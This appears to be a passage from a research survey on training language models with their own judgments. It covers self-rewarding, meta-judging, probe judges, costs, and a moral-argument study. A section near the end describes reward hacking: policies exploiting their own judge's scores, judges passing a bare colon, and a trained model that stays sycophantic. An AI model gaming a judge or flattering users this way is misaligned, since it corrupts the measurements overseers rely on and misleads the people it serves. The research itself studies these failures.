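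This slows learning because of how DPO updates the model. Each update pushes the weights in the direction that makes the winner more probable and away from the direction that makes the loser more probable. If the two answers are near-paraphrases, the two pushes almost cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the difference between them is at most a constant times the distance between the answers' internal representations, assuming that each answer has a single representation and that the pushes change smoothly with it.

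Weak updates do little harm if the two responses in a pair are equally good, since there is nothing to learn from comparing them. But if one is still slightly better, the small gap makes the judge's label less reliable. If the better response's true advantage falls from 0.9 to 0.1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the judge chooses as that model predicts, the judge's accuracy drops from 71% to 52%, so almost half the remaining updates favor the worse response.

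Wang and colleagues' solution is to take losing answers from an earlier version of the model. The current model and the original supervised model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model grades all fourteen. The current model's best answer becomes the winner, and the worst of the fourteen becomes the loser. Training on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model grades one of them above its own best, that answer replaces the winner. The current model then trains on the upgraded pairs.

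Two rounds of this method, which take about as much computation as four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, raised the raw win rate to 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary method. Nearly all of the improvement came from the old losing answers, since four rounds without the future model reached 29.1%. The advantage was much smaller for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, at 33.7% against 32.9%.

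Longer answers do not explain most of the gains. Average length grew from 1,324 characters to 1,882 with the ordinary method and 2,063 with the new one, but about four fifths of each method's gain remained after controlling for length. Bias in the grading is harder to rule out, because GPT-4o both graded the results and filtered the judge's training examples, keeping only those where its own ranking matched the ratings in the dataset. Both methods started with the same judge, so this filtering can't by itself explain why one did better. But if the judge had learned some of GPT-4o's preferences, the method that followed the judge more effectively would also score better with GPT-4o.

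Here, though, scores on tests with fixed answers also improved. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 53.0% to 55.0% with ordinary self-rewarding and to 56.3% with the new method. Accuracy on a set of programming problems rose from 22.0% to 23.8% and 26.2%, respectively. These gains are much smaller than those in GPT-4o's evaluations, but they are hard to explain by response length or a judge's taste.

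### Training the judge as well

Gains may also fade because training improves the model's writing but not its judging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* therefore trains Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, to judge as well as write. The model writes seven answers to each prompt, grades each answer eleven times, and then, as a "meta-judge", compares its own judgments.

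For each prompt, the researchers take the answer whose eleven grades vary most. The meta-judge compares the judgments on that answer two at a time, in both orders, and picks the one that applies the grading rules more accurately. A rating system like the one used for chess players turns these choices into a ranking. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked judgments form a preference pair, so DPO can train the model's judging the same way it trains its answering.

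The method also controls length when it chooses between answers. If the average grades run from 3 to 5 and the tolerance is 0.4, all answers graded 4.2 or higher count as equally good, and the shortest of them becomes the winner. The loser is the longest answer graded 3.8 or lower.

The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 graded, rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over four rounds, while the average answer stayed at about 2,000 characters. Supervised training on the judging examples from Yuan and colleagues had already raised the win rate to 25.5%, and ordinary self-rewarding with the same length control raised it from there to 35.5%. The meta-judge therefore added only 3.9 of the 16.5 points. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests also graded by GPT-4, the model trained with the meta-judge scored 1.8 points higher than the one trained with ordinary self-rewarding, with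 a margin of error of about two points on each score.

It is also unclear whether the extra points came from better judging. The researchers measured how often each trained model agreed with GPT-4 on 170 pairs of answers from the original Llama model, all of which GPT-4 had judged consistently. The meta-rewarded model agreed 57.4% of the time and the ordinary one 53.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the difference could be chance. When each model instead picked the best and worst of seven answers, as it does when making training pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the order 64.5% and 64.4% of the time, respectively, counting ties as half. The best and worst answers are easier to tell apart, which helps explain how a weak judge can still train a better policy.

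Training also made the meta-judge more biased. When two judgments gave different grades, it chose the one with the higher grade 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round. It also became much more likely to choose whichever judgment came first. Because the meta-judge rewarded high grades, the judge learned to give them, and its average grade rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. That left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they name the bias towards the first position as one obstacle to further improvement.

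In *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the model compares each answer with every other answer in its group and rewards answers according to how many comparisons they win. Because it doesn't assign grades, they can't bunch up at the top of a scale. A second reward trains the judge to give verdicts that are consistent with one another. Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 52.4% to 59.9%, close to that of the much larger Qwen3-32B.

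This result is useful because the starting model was already strong, and the length correction rules out the simplest alternative explanation. But consistency is a weak standard for a judge, since one that always picks the more confident answer can be perfectly consistent. A language model grading the final test might have the same bias, so human ratings or tests with known answers would be needed to show whether the answers improved.

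### Checking the gains in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to test self-judgment because developers can withhold the answers during training and use them to measure the result. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the original method does poorly on mathematics because it gives a single grade to a long solution. In their test, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.32 when it graded whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two versions of a single step.

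Their policy therefore judges its own steps as it writes a solution. At each point, it proposes six possible next steps and compares each one with the others. It adds the step with the most wins to the solution and saves the best and worst steps as a preference pair. If all six tie, it goes back to the previous step and tries again. DPO then trains the policy on these pairs, with the problem and the earlier steps as the prompt.

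The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for two Qwen2.5-Math models.

| Model and method | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole solutions | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| 7B, single steps | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| 72B, whole solutions | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| 72B, single steps | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |

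Training on judgments of individual steps improved both the 7B and 72B models, while training on judgments of whole solutions left the 72B model slightly worse than it began. Answers were graded against answer keys, so these gains can't come from a grader's preferences. However, the averages weight every test equally, including two competition exams with only 30 and 40 questions, on which the 72B model gained three and five correct answers. On the four larger tests, training on step judgments raised the average score by 1.3 points for the 72B model and 2.6 points for the 7B model.

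The judges also learned from a strong outside model. To make the judging examples, Zhang and colleagues trained a scorer on PRM800K, a collection of labelled solution steps, and used it to find pairs of better and worse steps. OpenAI's o1 then judged each pair and explained its verdict. The researchers kept the examples where o1 agreed with the scorer and gave the same verdict whichever step came first. After training on about 4,200 of these examples, the 7B judge was 92.8% accurate on held-out pairs and the 72B judge was 95.6% accurate. Three rounds later, the figures were 92.2% and 95.6%. The policies therefore improved by using judges that were already good, and the judges themselves did not get better.

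Simonds and colleagues came closer to doing without a teacher, because their judge, a frozen copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, had not been trained on examples of judging. But its success on Countdown depended on a prompt that they had revised repeatedly so that the judge would accept fewer wrong answers. To revise the prompt this way, they had to know which answers were wrong, though they did not use this knowledge to compute the reward.

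Simonds and colleagues then tried a closed loop on integrals from the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition. The model generated 9,000 practice integrals in the style of the exam, solved them, and trained on the frozen copy's verdicts. Its exam score reached 43% and then levelled off. They describe this as an 8% improvement over the original model. They checked the final answers by hand, so correct integrals in the wrong computer format still counted. The result is good evidence that the model got better at integration, because an answer's length or style had no bearing on whether it was right.

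The exam has only 20 questions, though, so each is worth five percentage points. The researchers note that the model passed GPT-4o, which scored 42%, but the gap is less than one question. They suspect that progress stopped because the judge stayed frozen. In another run, they used GPT-4o to judge a version of Qwen that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's models. Qwen's score rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o was worse at solving the problems than Qwen was even before training. This run did not use self-judgment, but it shows that a judge can be useful on problems it often fails to solve.

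### Can a changing judge keep the loop going?

If a frozen judge limits progress, updating the judge should let the policy improve further, provided the updates don't just repeat its existing judgments. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, August 2026) looks for preference pairs whose order is predictable from how the answers were made. The system has two policies that start as copies of the same Qwen3 base model. The "challenger" learns to write tasks that the "solver" answers badly, and the solver learns to answer them well. A third model, the judge, scores the answers.

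The judge learns from two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's because only the solver has been trained to answer. In the second, the challenger splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8. It agreed with 88% of the first kind of label at the start and about 66% later, as the tasks got harder. It agreed with only 21% of the second kind in the first round. That figure passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70–80%, presumably because the solver had become better at the smaller parts. Although the rule labelled the pairs without a judge, its accuracy depended on how capable the solver already was.

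With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scores rose through all ten rounds, while two rival methods peaked after two. The comparison with a frozen judge is more informative:

| | Starting model | Frozen judge | Updated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with checkable answers | 44.9 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Open-ended tests | 9.6 | 16.4 | 20.8 |

Most of the improvement came without updating the judge, but scores with this frozen judge levelled off after about three rounds. Updating the judge helped most on open-ended tasks, where it added 4.4 points. That gain needs some caution because the choice of judge mattered nearly as much. Replacing the frozen judge with a smaller frozen one raised the open-ended score from 16.4 to 19.6.

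The scores in the first row of the table come from answer keys and automatic checks. The open-ended scores come from Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, neither of which was used in training. Qwen3.6 belongs to the same family as the policy and might favour its style, but this would affect the comparison between the frozen and updated versions only if one wrote more in that style than the other. The largest open-ended gain was on AlpacaEval 2, where the length-adjusted score rose from 6.2% to 28.6%.

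Despite its name, J-Zero starts from an external reward model. Its judge began as the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from the earlier benchmark comparison, which had already been trained on a large amount of preference data. J-Zero shows that a separate judge can keep learning without new human labels, but not that the policy could have supplied the judgments itself. Chu and colleagues leave to future work a version in which one generative model fills all three roles.

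The gain also depends on the starting policy. The Qwen3 policies had only been pretrained, so some of their early gain may come from learning to answer requests at all. When Chu and colleagues started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, the score on checkable tests rose by 1.9 points and the open-ended score by only 0.4. Two other tuned models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, gained more, but on tests that a language model graded.

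## Does self-judgment train as good a model as a separate reward model?

A policy that improves by training on its own judgments might have improved more with a separate reward model. To find out, researchers have to change only the source of the reward. Few experiments do this cleanly, because researchers who change the judge often also use a new algorithm or new labels.

### One model that writes and judges

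Lee, Kim and colleagues made the most direct comparison when they tested their method, SELF-JUDGE, against RLHF. They started every method from the same pretrained model, Llama 2 7B, and used the same human labels, from dialogues that Anthropic had released. For RLHF, they trained a policy on good answers and a separate reward model on preference pairs. For SELF-JUDGE, they trained a single model both to write, by imitating good answers, and to judge, by answering "A" or "B" when asked which of two answers was better.

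They then made two copies of this model. One became the policy and wrote two answers to each prompt. The other stayed frozen and chose between the answers, comparing each pair in both orders. They trained the policy on each choice with DPO, and it then wrote new answers for the next step.

The most accurate version of the joint model matched held-out human preferences 68.32% of the time, compared with 66.11% for the reward model. But that version wrote badly, so the main experiment started from a version trained to imitate more good answers, which judged with 67.84% accuracy. On the original AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, SELF-JUDGE won 44.88% of its comparisons and RLHF won 33.46%.

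Eleven points is a lot to get from a judge that was less than two points more accurate, and much of the gain probably comes from the training algorithm. The RLHF policy learned from numerical scores through PPO, while the SELF-JUDGE policy learned from fresh pairs through DPO. Lee, Kim and colleagues didn't run the version that would separate the two causes, in which the reward model ranks the fresh pairs for DPO. They did vary the pairs while keeping the joint model:

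| Pairs used for DPO | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|
| A fixed set of human-labelled pairs | 28.57% |
| Pairs from the starting policy, ranked by the joint model | 32.03% |
| Fresh pairs from the current policy, ranked by the joint model | 44.88% |

They also replaced the reward model with the judge in RLHF, leaving the rest of the optimiser unchanged. The reward was the probability the judge gave to the policy's answer when comparing it with the human-preferred one. Policies trained this way won 26.18% to 29.63% of comparisons, so the reward model did better here.

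Lee, Kim and colleagues conclude that such a probability doesn't work as a score for a single answer. One reason may be that it levels off as it nears 100%, while a reward model's scores have no such ceiling. On the Bradley-Terry scale, raising an answer's advantage from 0 to 1 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73%, but going from 3 to 4 raises it only from 95% to 98%. A policy that already beats the comparison answer therefore gets little extra reward for improving further.

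The RLHF baseline also looks weak. It scored 4.29 out of ten on MT-Bench, while a model with only supervised training scored 4.63. On UltraFeedback, a second dataset with labels from GPT-4, SELF-JUDGE won 80.75% of AlpacaEval comparisons and RLHF won 71.68%. But ordinary DPO on fixed pairs won 80.25% without using a judge in training. The researchers didn't tune the settings of any method, which may have hurt PPO more than DPO.

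Response length is another possible cause, because these win rates don't correct for it. When asked to name Chris Tucker's first film, one of the other trained models answered in nine words, while the SELF-JUDGE policy wrote a paragraph about his career that called the comedy *Rush Hour* a drama.

SELF-JUDGE therefore shows that a policy can train well without a separate reward network. The method still relied on human annotation, since the judge learned from the same preferences as the reward model. Lee, Kim and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation.

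### Replacing the people who label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues, instead compares human and AI preference labels, using each set to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. For summaries, people preferred the policy trained with human labels to the supervised starting model 73% of the time, and the policy trained with labels from the largest PaLM 2 model 71% of the time. When people compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred each half the time. This is good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones for summaries, but the labeller was a much larger model than the policy.

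Direct RLAIF, in which the judge grades the policy's outputs during training, worked well even when the judge was the same size as the policy. The trained policy beat the starting model 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy trained with a reward model that learned from a same-size judge's labels. When people compared the two policies directly, they preferred the one trained by direct grading 60% of the time.

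Direct judgment beat the reward model in the summary experiment but lost to it in the RLHF test with SELF-JUDGE. However, the two reward models were trained on different labels. The one in the summary experiment learned from the AI judge's labels, so it was an imperfect copy of a judge that the researchers could have consulted directly. It also went out of date as the policy changed. The one in the SELF-JUDGE experiment learned from human labels. The 74% for direct grading is close to the 73% for RLHF with human labels, but these figures come from separate comparisons with the starting model.

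### A small policy as its own judge

Judging is easier when the judge has a list of what to look for. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on medical and scientific questions that each came with a rubric. An answer earned points for each criterion that a frozen copy of the starting policy decided it met.

Normally, every token in an answer gets the same credit. Grad2Reward divides the points between tokens according to how much each one influenced the verdict. The judge represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding e. The method calculates the gradient g, which measures how the log-probability of the verdict responds to small changes in e, and multiplies the two:

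influence of token t = gₜ · eₜ

This estimates each token's influence, which is how far the log-probability would fall if the token's embedding were set to zero. A softmax then turns the influences into shares that add up to one. If a criterion is worth 5 points and a token has a 10% share, the token gets 0.5 points before the method rescales the total.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much self-judgment lowers performance by changing the judge while keeping the policy, the rubrics and the method the same. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and a larger Qwen3 model graded the final answers.

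| Judge during training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| Copy of the policy, 1.5B | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 45.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 43.7 | 34.5 | 56.8 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 | 45.3 |

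Training the policy with a frozen copy of itself as the judge raised its average score by about ten points. A judge twenty times larger added only 0.7 more, even though it was apparently the same model as the final grader, which should have helped. Each test has only 500 questions and the paper gives no margins of error, so the differences between judges could be due to chance. The method of turning verdicts into rewards mattered more. When every token in an answer shared one reward, the average was 41.7.

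The rubrics probably explain why such a small judge was enough. Deciding whether an answer "tells the user to go to the hospital if unconscious" takes much less medical knowledge than deciding whether the advice is good, because the rubric already contains that knowledge. The policy replaced a larger judge but still relied on an outside standard, such as the published survey articles that ResearchQA's criteria come from.

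A rubric can also miss errors it doesn't list. Zhang and colleagues present an answer about malaria drugs as an example of their method's accuracy. The answer contains the claim that chloroquine doesn't work against *Plasmodium falciparum*, one of the main malaria parasites, and later the claim that the drug works against most strains of malaria.

None of these open-ended experiments includes a trained reward model. The paper compares Grad2Reward with trained reward models in mathematics, but in that comparison Grad2Reward's signal also comes from a trained reward model instead of the policy, so the result isn't evidence about self-judgment.

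### Asking the same judge a different question

Without a rubric, direct self-judgment can be much less useful. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of training without labelled answers. The tasks were to identify a speaker's sentiment, detect humour, explain why someone in a video did something, and follow preferences a user had mentioned earlier. Every method started from Qwen3.5-9B, and the scores are averages over three training runs.

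One method used a frozen copy of the policy to judge the candidate answers directly. Another, called RLCE, used the same frozen model to look for evidence. Suppose one answer interprets "Nice job" as praise and another as sarcasm. The model first writes tests that would favour one answer over the other, such as whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words. It then checks each test against the recording. An answer's score is

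share of supporting tests passed − share of opposing tests passed

If three of the four tests for sarcasm pass and one of the four for praise passes, sarcasm scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and praise scores −0.5. Every attempt that gave the winning answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The number of attempts that gave an answer doesn't affect its score, so the policy's most common mistake has no advantage over rarer answers.

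| Task | Starting model | Direct self-judgment | RLCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 64.9 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| Humour | 63.1 | 60.4 | 69.5 |
| Intention | 55.3 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| User preferences | 44.7 | 46.7 | 75.4 |

Direct self-judgment gained about two points on three tasks and lost nearly three points on humour. RLCE did better on all four, although its advantage on intentions was within the variation between runs. Both methods used the same model as judge, so the weak results of direct judgment don't mean the model lacked the necessary knowledge. On sentiment, the combined verdict was right 54% of the time with one test and 69% with twelve.

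The very large gain on user preferences needs more caution, because the relevant preference often appears explicitly in the conversation, where a test can check for it, and because another language model, GPT-5-nano, graded the answers. In single training runs on this task, RLCE scored 77.8 when it wrote new tests for the policy's latest answers, but only 46.6 when it kept the original tests. Fixed tests become less useful as the policy stops giving the answers they were written to tell apart.

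Ong and colleagues didn't include a reward model trained on human labels, so their study can't show how much of the possible gain self-judgment captures. They also used labelled validation examples to choose which checkpoint to test for every method, so none of the methods was entirely label-free.

### A probe that outperformed a larger judge

A small reward model can also be built from a language model's internal activity and a few hundred labelled answers. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen Qwen3 model a question, an answer and one criterion. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal state at the last token whether the answer met the criterion. For the training experiments, they used 500 answers labelled by GPT-4o, which contained 3,766 separate judgments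 and cost about $2.43.

They then trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions with different judges, keeping the rubrics, data and GRPO settings fixed. GPT-4o scored the trained policies. The middle column below shows each judge's agreement with GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers, measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to criteria that an answer meets and criteria that it misses. The probes in that column were trained on a larger sample than the probes used to train the policies.

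| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 0.232 |
| Probe, 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8B | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The policy trained with the 1.7B probe scored 0.643, against 0.594 for the policy trained with an 8B model that wrote out its verdicts. However, GPT-4o graded both policies, and the probe, unlike the 8B model, had learned to imitate GPT-4o. Raters from the research team preferred the probe-trained policy to the starting policy in 72 of 100 blind comparisons, but the paper reports no human comparison of the two trained policies.

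Neither judge was a copy of the policy. The probe is a small external reward model, and its success is evidence that such a model can be hard to beat. It also suggests that a model can have much more to contribute as a judge than its written verdicts show. On the fixed answers, the 1.7B model scored only 0.443 when it wrote its verdicts, compared with 0.835 through a probe. A policy might hold similarly useful information about its own answers, but extracting it with a probe requires outside labels.

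### Why a more accurate judge can train a worse policy

The 8B probe agreed best with GPT-4o on fixed answers but trained the worst of the five policies. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many of the policy's answers scores close to the maximum. GRPO learns nothing from identical scores, and when scores are nearly identical, dividing by their standard deviation magnifies tiny differences that may be noise. SELF-JUDGE reports a smaller mismatch between judge accuracy and policy quality on UltraFeedback. Training the judge to apply separate principles and explain its choices raised its accuracy from 80.5% to 84.0%, but the resulting policy's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 80.75% to 79.98%.

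Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied this mismatch in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This "Gold" model agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its labels to train smaller judges, and later used it as the standard for comparing the policies trained with those judges.

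The smaller judges were either thinking judges, which reasoned before giving a verdict and learned through GRPO, or answer-only judges, which gave a verdict immediately and learned through supervised fine-tuning. Thinking judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size. But when the judges ranked new pairs of answers for DPO, policies trained on the answer-only judges' rankings reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons.

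Even between versions of the same judge, a higher test score did not always mean a better trained policy. A 4B thinking judge that scored 79.2% on the fixed test trained a better policy than a later version that scored 82.3%.

Raychev and colleagues use the DPO loss to explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the policy's margin for the better answer over the worse one, measured relative to the reference model. If a judge reverses the label, the gradient of the loss changes by

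β × (gradient of Δ)

The damage from an error therefore depends on the pair. Suppose two judges each get eight of ten pairs right. The first judge's errors are on near-paraphrases, where the gradient of Δ has size 0.1, and the second's are on very different answers, where it has size 1. If each judge's two errors push the update in the same direction, they shift the total by 0.2β for the first judge and 2β for the second, which is ten times as much despite their equal accuracy.

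A fixed test of human-written stories also doesn't measure how well a judge compares the stories the policy writes during training. Nor does it capture the effect of the training code discarding pairs when the judge's verdict changes with the presentation order, which leaves the policy with different pairs to learn from under different judges. The researchers didn't measure how much any of these mechanisms contributed to their results.

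Which judge trains the better policy can also depend on when training stops. In one run, a 4B policy trained by a thinking judge reached a Gold rating of 803 at step 320, then fell to 501 by step 460. Over the same period, its rating from the judge that trained it rose from 1,808 to 1,971. Another policy, trained by the same 4B model without any training as a judge, had a Gold rating of 542 at step 460, which was its highest. The trained judge's policy was therefore 261 points better when the two are compared at their peaks, but 41 points worse at step 460. Across the eight matched settings, policies trained by thinking judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained by answer-only judges.

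The comparison between thinking and answer-only judges depends heavily on the Gold model, which is an answer-only Qwen3 model and may share the answer-only judges' preferences. When a larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the policy trained by the answer-only judge in 42, too small a margin to show which policy was better. No people rated the stories. High Gold ratings also did not guarantee variety. When one answer-only run reached its peak Gold rating, 94% of its stories had the same opening line.

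These judges were separate models, but the effect of their size is relevant to self-judgment because a policy that judges itself can't have a larger judge. With a 4B policy, replacing a 4B answer-only judge with a 14B one raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719. In Grad2Reward, a larger judge made almost no difference, probably because the rubric already specified what a good answer must contain. Relying on a policy's own judgment may therefore hurt most on tasks like fiction, where nobody can specify that in advance.

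### What each arrangement costs

Lee, Kim and colleagues count three copies of the model for RLHF (the policy, the reference and the reward model) and two for SELF-JUDGE. At two bytes per parameter, dropping one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model saves 14 gigabytes of memory. The saving is smaller if the reward model is smaller than the policy. Xie and colleagues' 1.7B judge, for example, needs only about 3.4 gigabytes. A frozen self-judge also saves memory only if the algorithm already keeps a frozen reference, as DPO does, because otherwise the judge is an extra copy.

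Self-judgment can take more computation than a reward model, which scores each answer in one pass. A pairwise judge compares two answers at a time, usually in both orders. A rubric judge processes each answer again for every criterion, so eight answers and seven criteria require 56 judgments for one prompt. RLCE needs a set of tests in each direction for every pair of distinct answers, so four answers require twelve sets, and the model has to write each set before checking it. SELF-JUDGE limits computation by having the judge produce a single token. The judge in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* writes out its reasoning, so running it at every training step takes a lot of computation.

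Xie and colleagues measured how much time a smaller judge saves. By the checkpoint they compared, the 8B judge had used 24.98 hours of judging time and the 1.7B probe had used 2.33. The whole run took 11.2 hours with the 8B judge and 8.9 with the probe. This difference was much smaller because many judgments ran in parallel, and because generating the policy's answers and training on them also took time.

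| Method | Model needed for judging | What outsiders supplied |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF in the SELF-JUDGE comparison | Separate 7B reward model | 43,835 human preference pairs |
| SELF-JUDGE | The frozen reference | The same 43,835 pairs |
| Grad2Reward | Frozen 1.5B copy of the policy | A rubric for every question |
| RLCE | Frozen 9B copy of the policy | Labelled examples for choosing checkpoints |
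| Probe | Separate 1.7B model | A rubric for every question and 3,766 labels from GPT-4o |

AI labels are now so cheap that self-judgment saves little by avoiding them, although this is the saving most often expected of it. The probe's labels cost $2.43, which is small compared with the cost of running the training. Every method in the table also uses some outside standard, whether preference pairs, rubrics or validation examples.

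Developers also need outside information to decide when to stop training. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the training judge's ratings kept rising, so they needed a second model to rate the policy and find its peak at step 320. Ong and colleagues used between 100 and 2,044 labelled validation examples per task to choose their checkpoints. A developer who uses self-judgment to avoid building a reward model may have to put part of the saved effort into an independent evaluation.

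## What happens when training exploits the model's own judgment?

In the creative-writing experiment, a second model's ratings of one policy's stories peaked, but ratings from the judge used to train it kept rising for another 140 steps. This is over-optimisation, in which training beyond some point raises a judge's score but lowers the quality the score was meant to measure.

Training can exploit a judge because the judge's score is only a proxy for quality, so the score can rise while the answers get worse. Suppose an answer to a medical question contains ten caveats, of which six are padding and four are warnings the patient needs. The judge gives an extra point for every caveat the policy drops. The policy drops the padding first, which raises the grade and improves the answer. When it goes on to drop the warnings, the grade keeps rising but the answer gets worse, and the grades alone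 don't show when this begins.

Random errors cause a milder version of the problem, because the answers with the highest scores tend to be ones the judge overrated. If true quality and the judge's error follow independent bell curves of equal width, an answer that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average.

Training can exploit external reward models too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large reward model in place of human raters and optimised policies against smaller reward models trained on its labels. As the policies moved further from their starting point, the small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

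A model can exploit its own judgment even without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had a language model revise essays in response to a model's feedback and grades. The grades rose with repeated revision, but human ratings did not. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that model judges sometimes passed an "answer" that contained only a colon, or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". A policy can produce such a string by chance during training, and if the judge rewards it, training makes it more common.

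### When the judge changes too

A frozen judge keeps the same standard throughout training, so a rise in its scores comes from the answers. A live judge shares the policy's weights, so its standard can shift too. If training makes the policy more likely to write confident verdicts, it may also make the judge score them higher, which would reward confidence more strongly in the next round.

A judge that improves along with the policy might instead stop rewarding a trick that worked earlier. In J-Zero, updating the judge produced a better policy than freezing it, although that judge was a separate reward model.

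Drift is sometimes easy to see in a judge's grades, as when the live judge's average grade rose in the Meta-Rewarding experiment. It doesn't show up in the average win rate when the judge compares answers instead. If eight answers compete in a round-robin, they win half their comparisons on average, however good they are. The average win rate therefore stays at one half throughout training, whether the policy is improving or only adapting to the judge's preferences.

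### Rewarding good arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, Google DeepMind, October 2026) studied a live judge during this kind of training, on a task without an answer key. It tried to improve a model's moral judgment by rewarding good moral arguments, on the premise that a model that argues well is more likely to judge well.

The researchers wanted dilemmas with no easy compromise, so they took them from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, extracted each dilemma and translated the situation and two competing duties into logical statements. A logic solver then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The researchers paired each of these 156 with five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, which gave 780 prompts.

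The model being trained was a small version of Gemma-4, which the paper calls 4B. It wrote eight arguments for each prompt, then judged all 28 pairs in both orders. It used the same weights for writing and judging, and these were updated at every training step. When judging, it considered 15 aspects of argument quality, from the relevance of the premises to the handling of counterarguments, but only its overall verdict counted towards the reward. If the verdict changed when the order was swapped, the pair counted as a tie.

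The Bradley-Terry model has no room for ties, so the researchers turned the verdicts into scores with an extension of it, the Rao-Kupper model:

P(A beats B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + ν × exp(s(B)))

Here s is an argument's strength and ν is a number greater than 1. The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With ν at 1.5, two equally strong arguments each win 40% of the time and tie 20% of the time. If A is stronger by 1, A wins 64% of the time, B wins 20% and they tie 16%. The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the results of arguments that were longer than the others in their group. Training favoured each argument according to how far its result exceeded the average of the other seven.

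Before training, the judge seemed good enough to provide the reward. The researchers tested it on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that crowdworkers had rated, showing it each pair in both orders. It preferred the same argument both times on about two thirds of the pairs, and 78.5% of those choices matched the human preference. The 31B model's consistent choices were only slightly more accurate, at 80.4%, but it failed to choose consistently on only 10.7% of the pairs, compared with 33.5% for the judge.

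### More decisive, but no wiser

Training changed how the policy argued. Between its first and second attempts at the same dilemmas, the words of obligation "must" and "should" became much more common, while "because" and "though" became rarer. Its sentences got shorter, and it weighed duties against each other less. Of the style features the researchers measured, the reward favoured words of obligation most.

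They then tested the policy on three outside benchmarks. MoralChoice presents dilemmas with two options, ELEPHANT contains posts from people asking for advice, and MORABLES asks for the moral of a fable. The last row of the table shows the results of the same test on human-written arguments.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options trade places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
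| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| As a judge, leaves a pair unresolved | 33.5% | 47.3% |

Training made the policy about twice as consistent on ambiguous dilemmas, but it remained just as sycophantic and got worse at interpreting fables. In almost half of the conflicts that ELEPHANT presents from both sides, the model agreed with whichever person was speaking. Consistency under reordering shows only that the order of the options doesn't decide the verdict, so a model that believed everything the user wrote could still pass that test perfectly.

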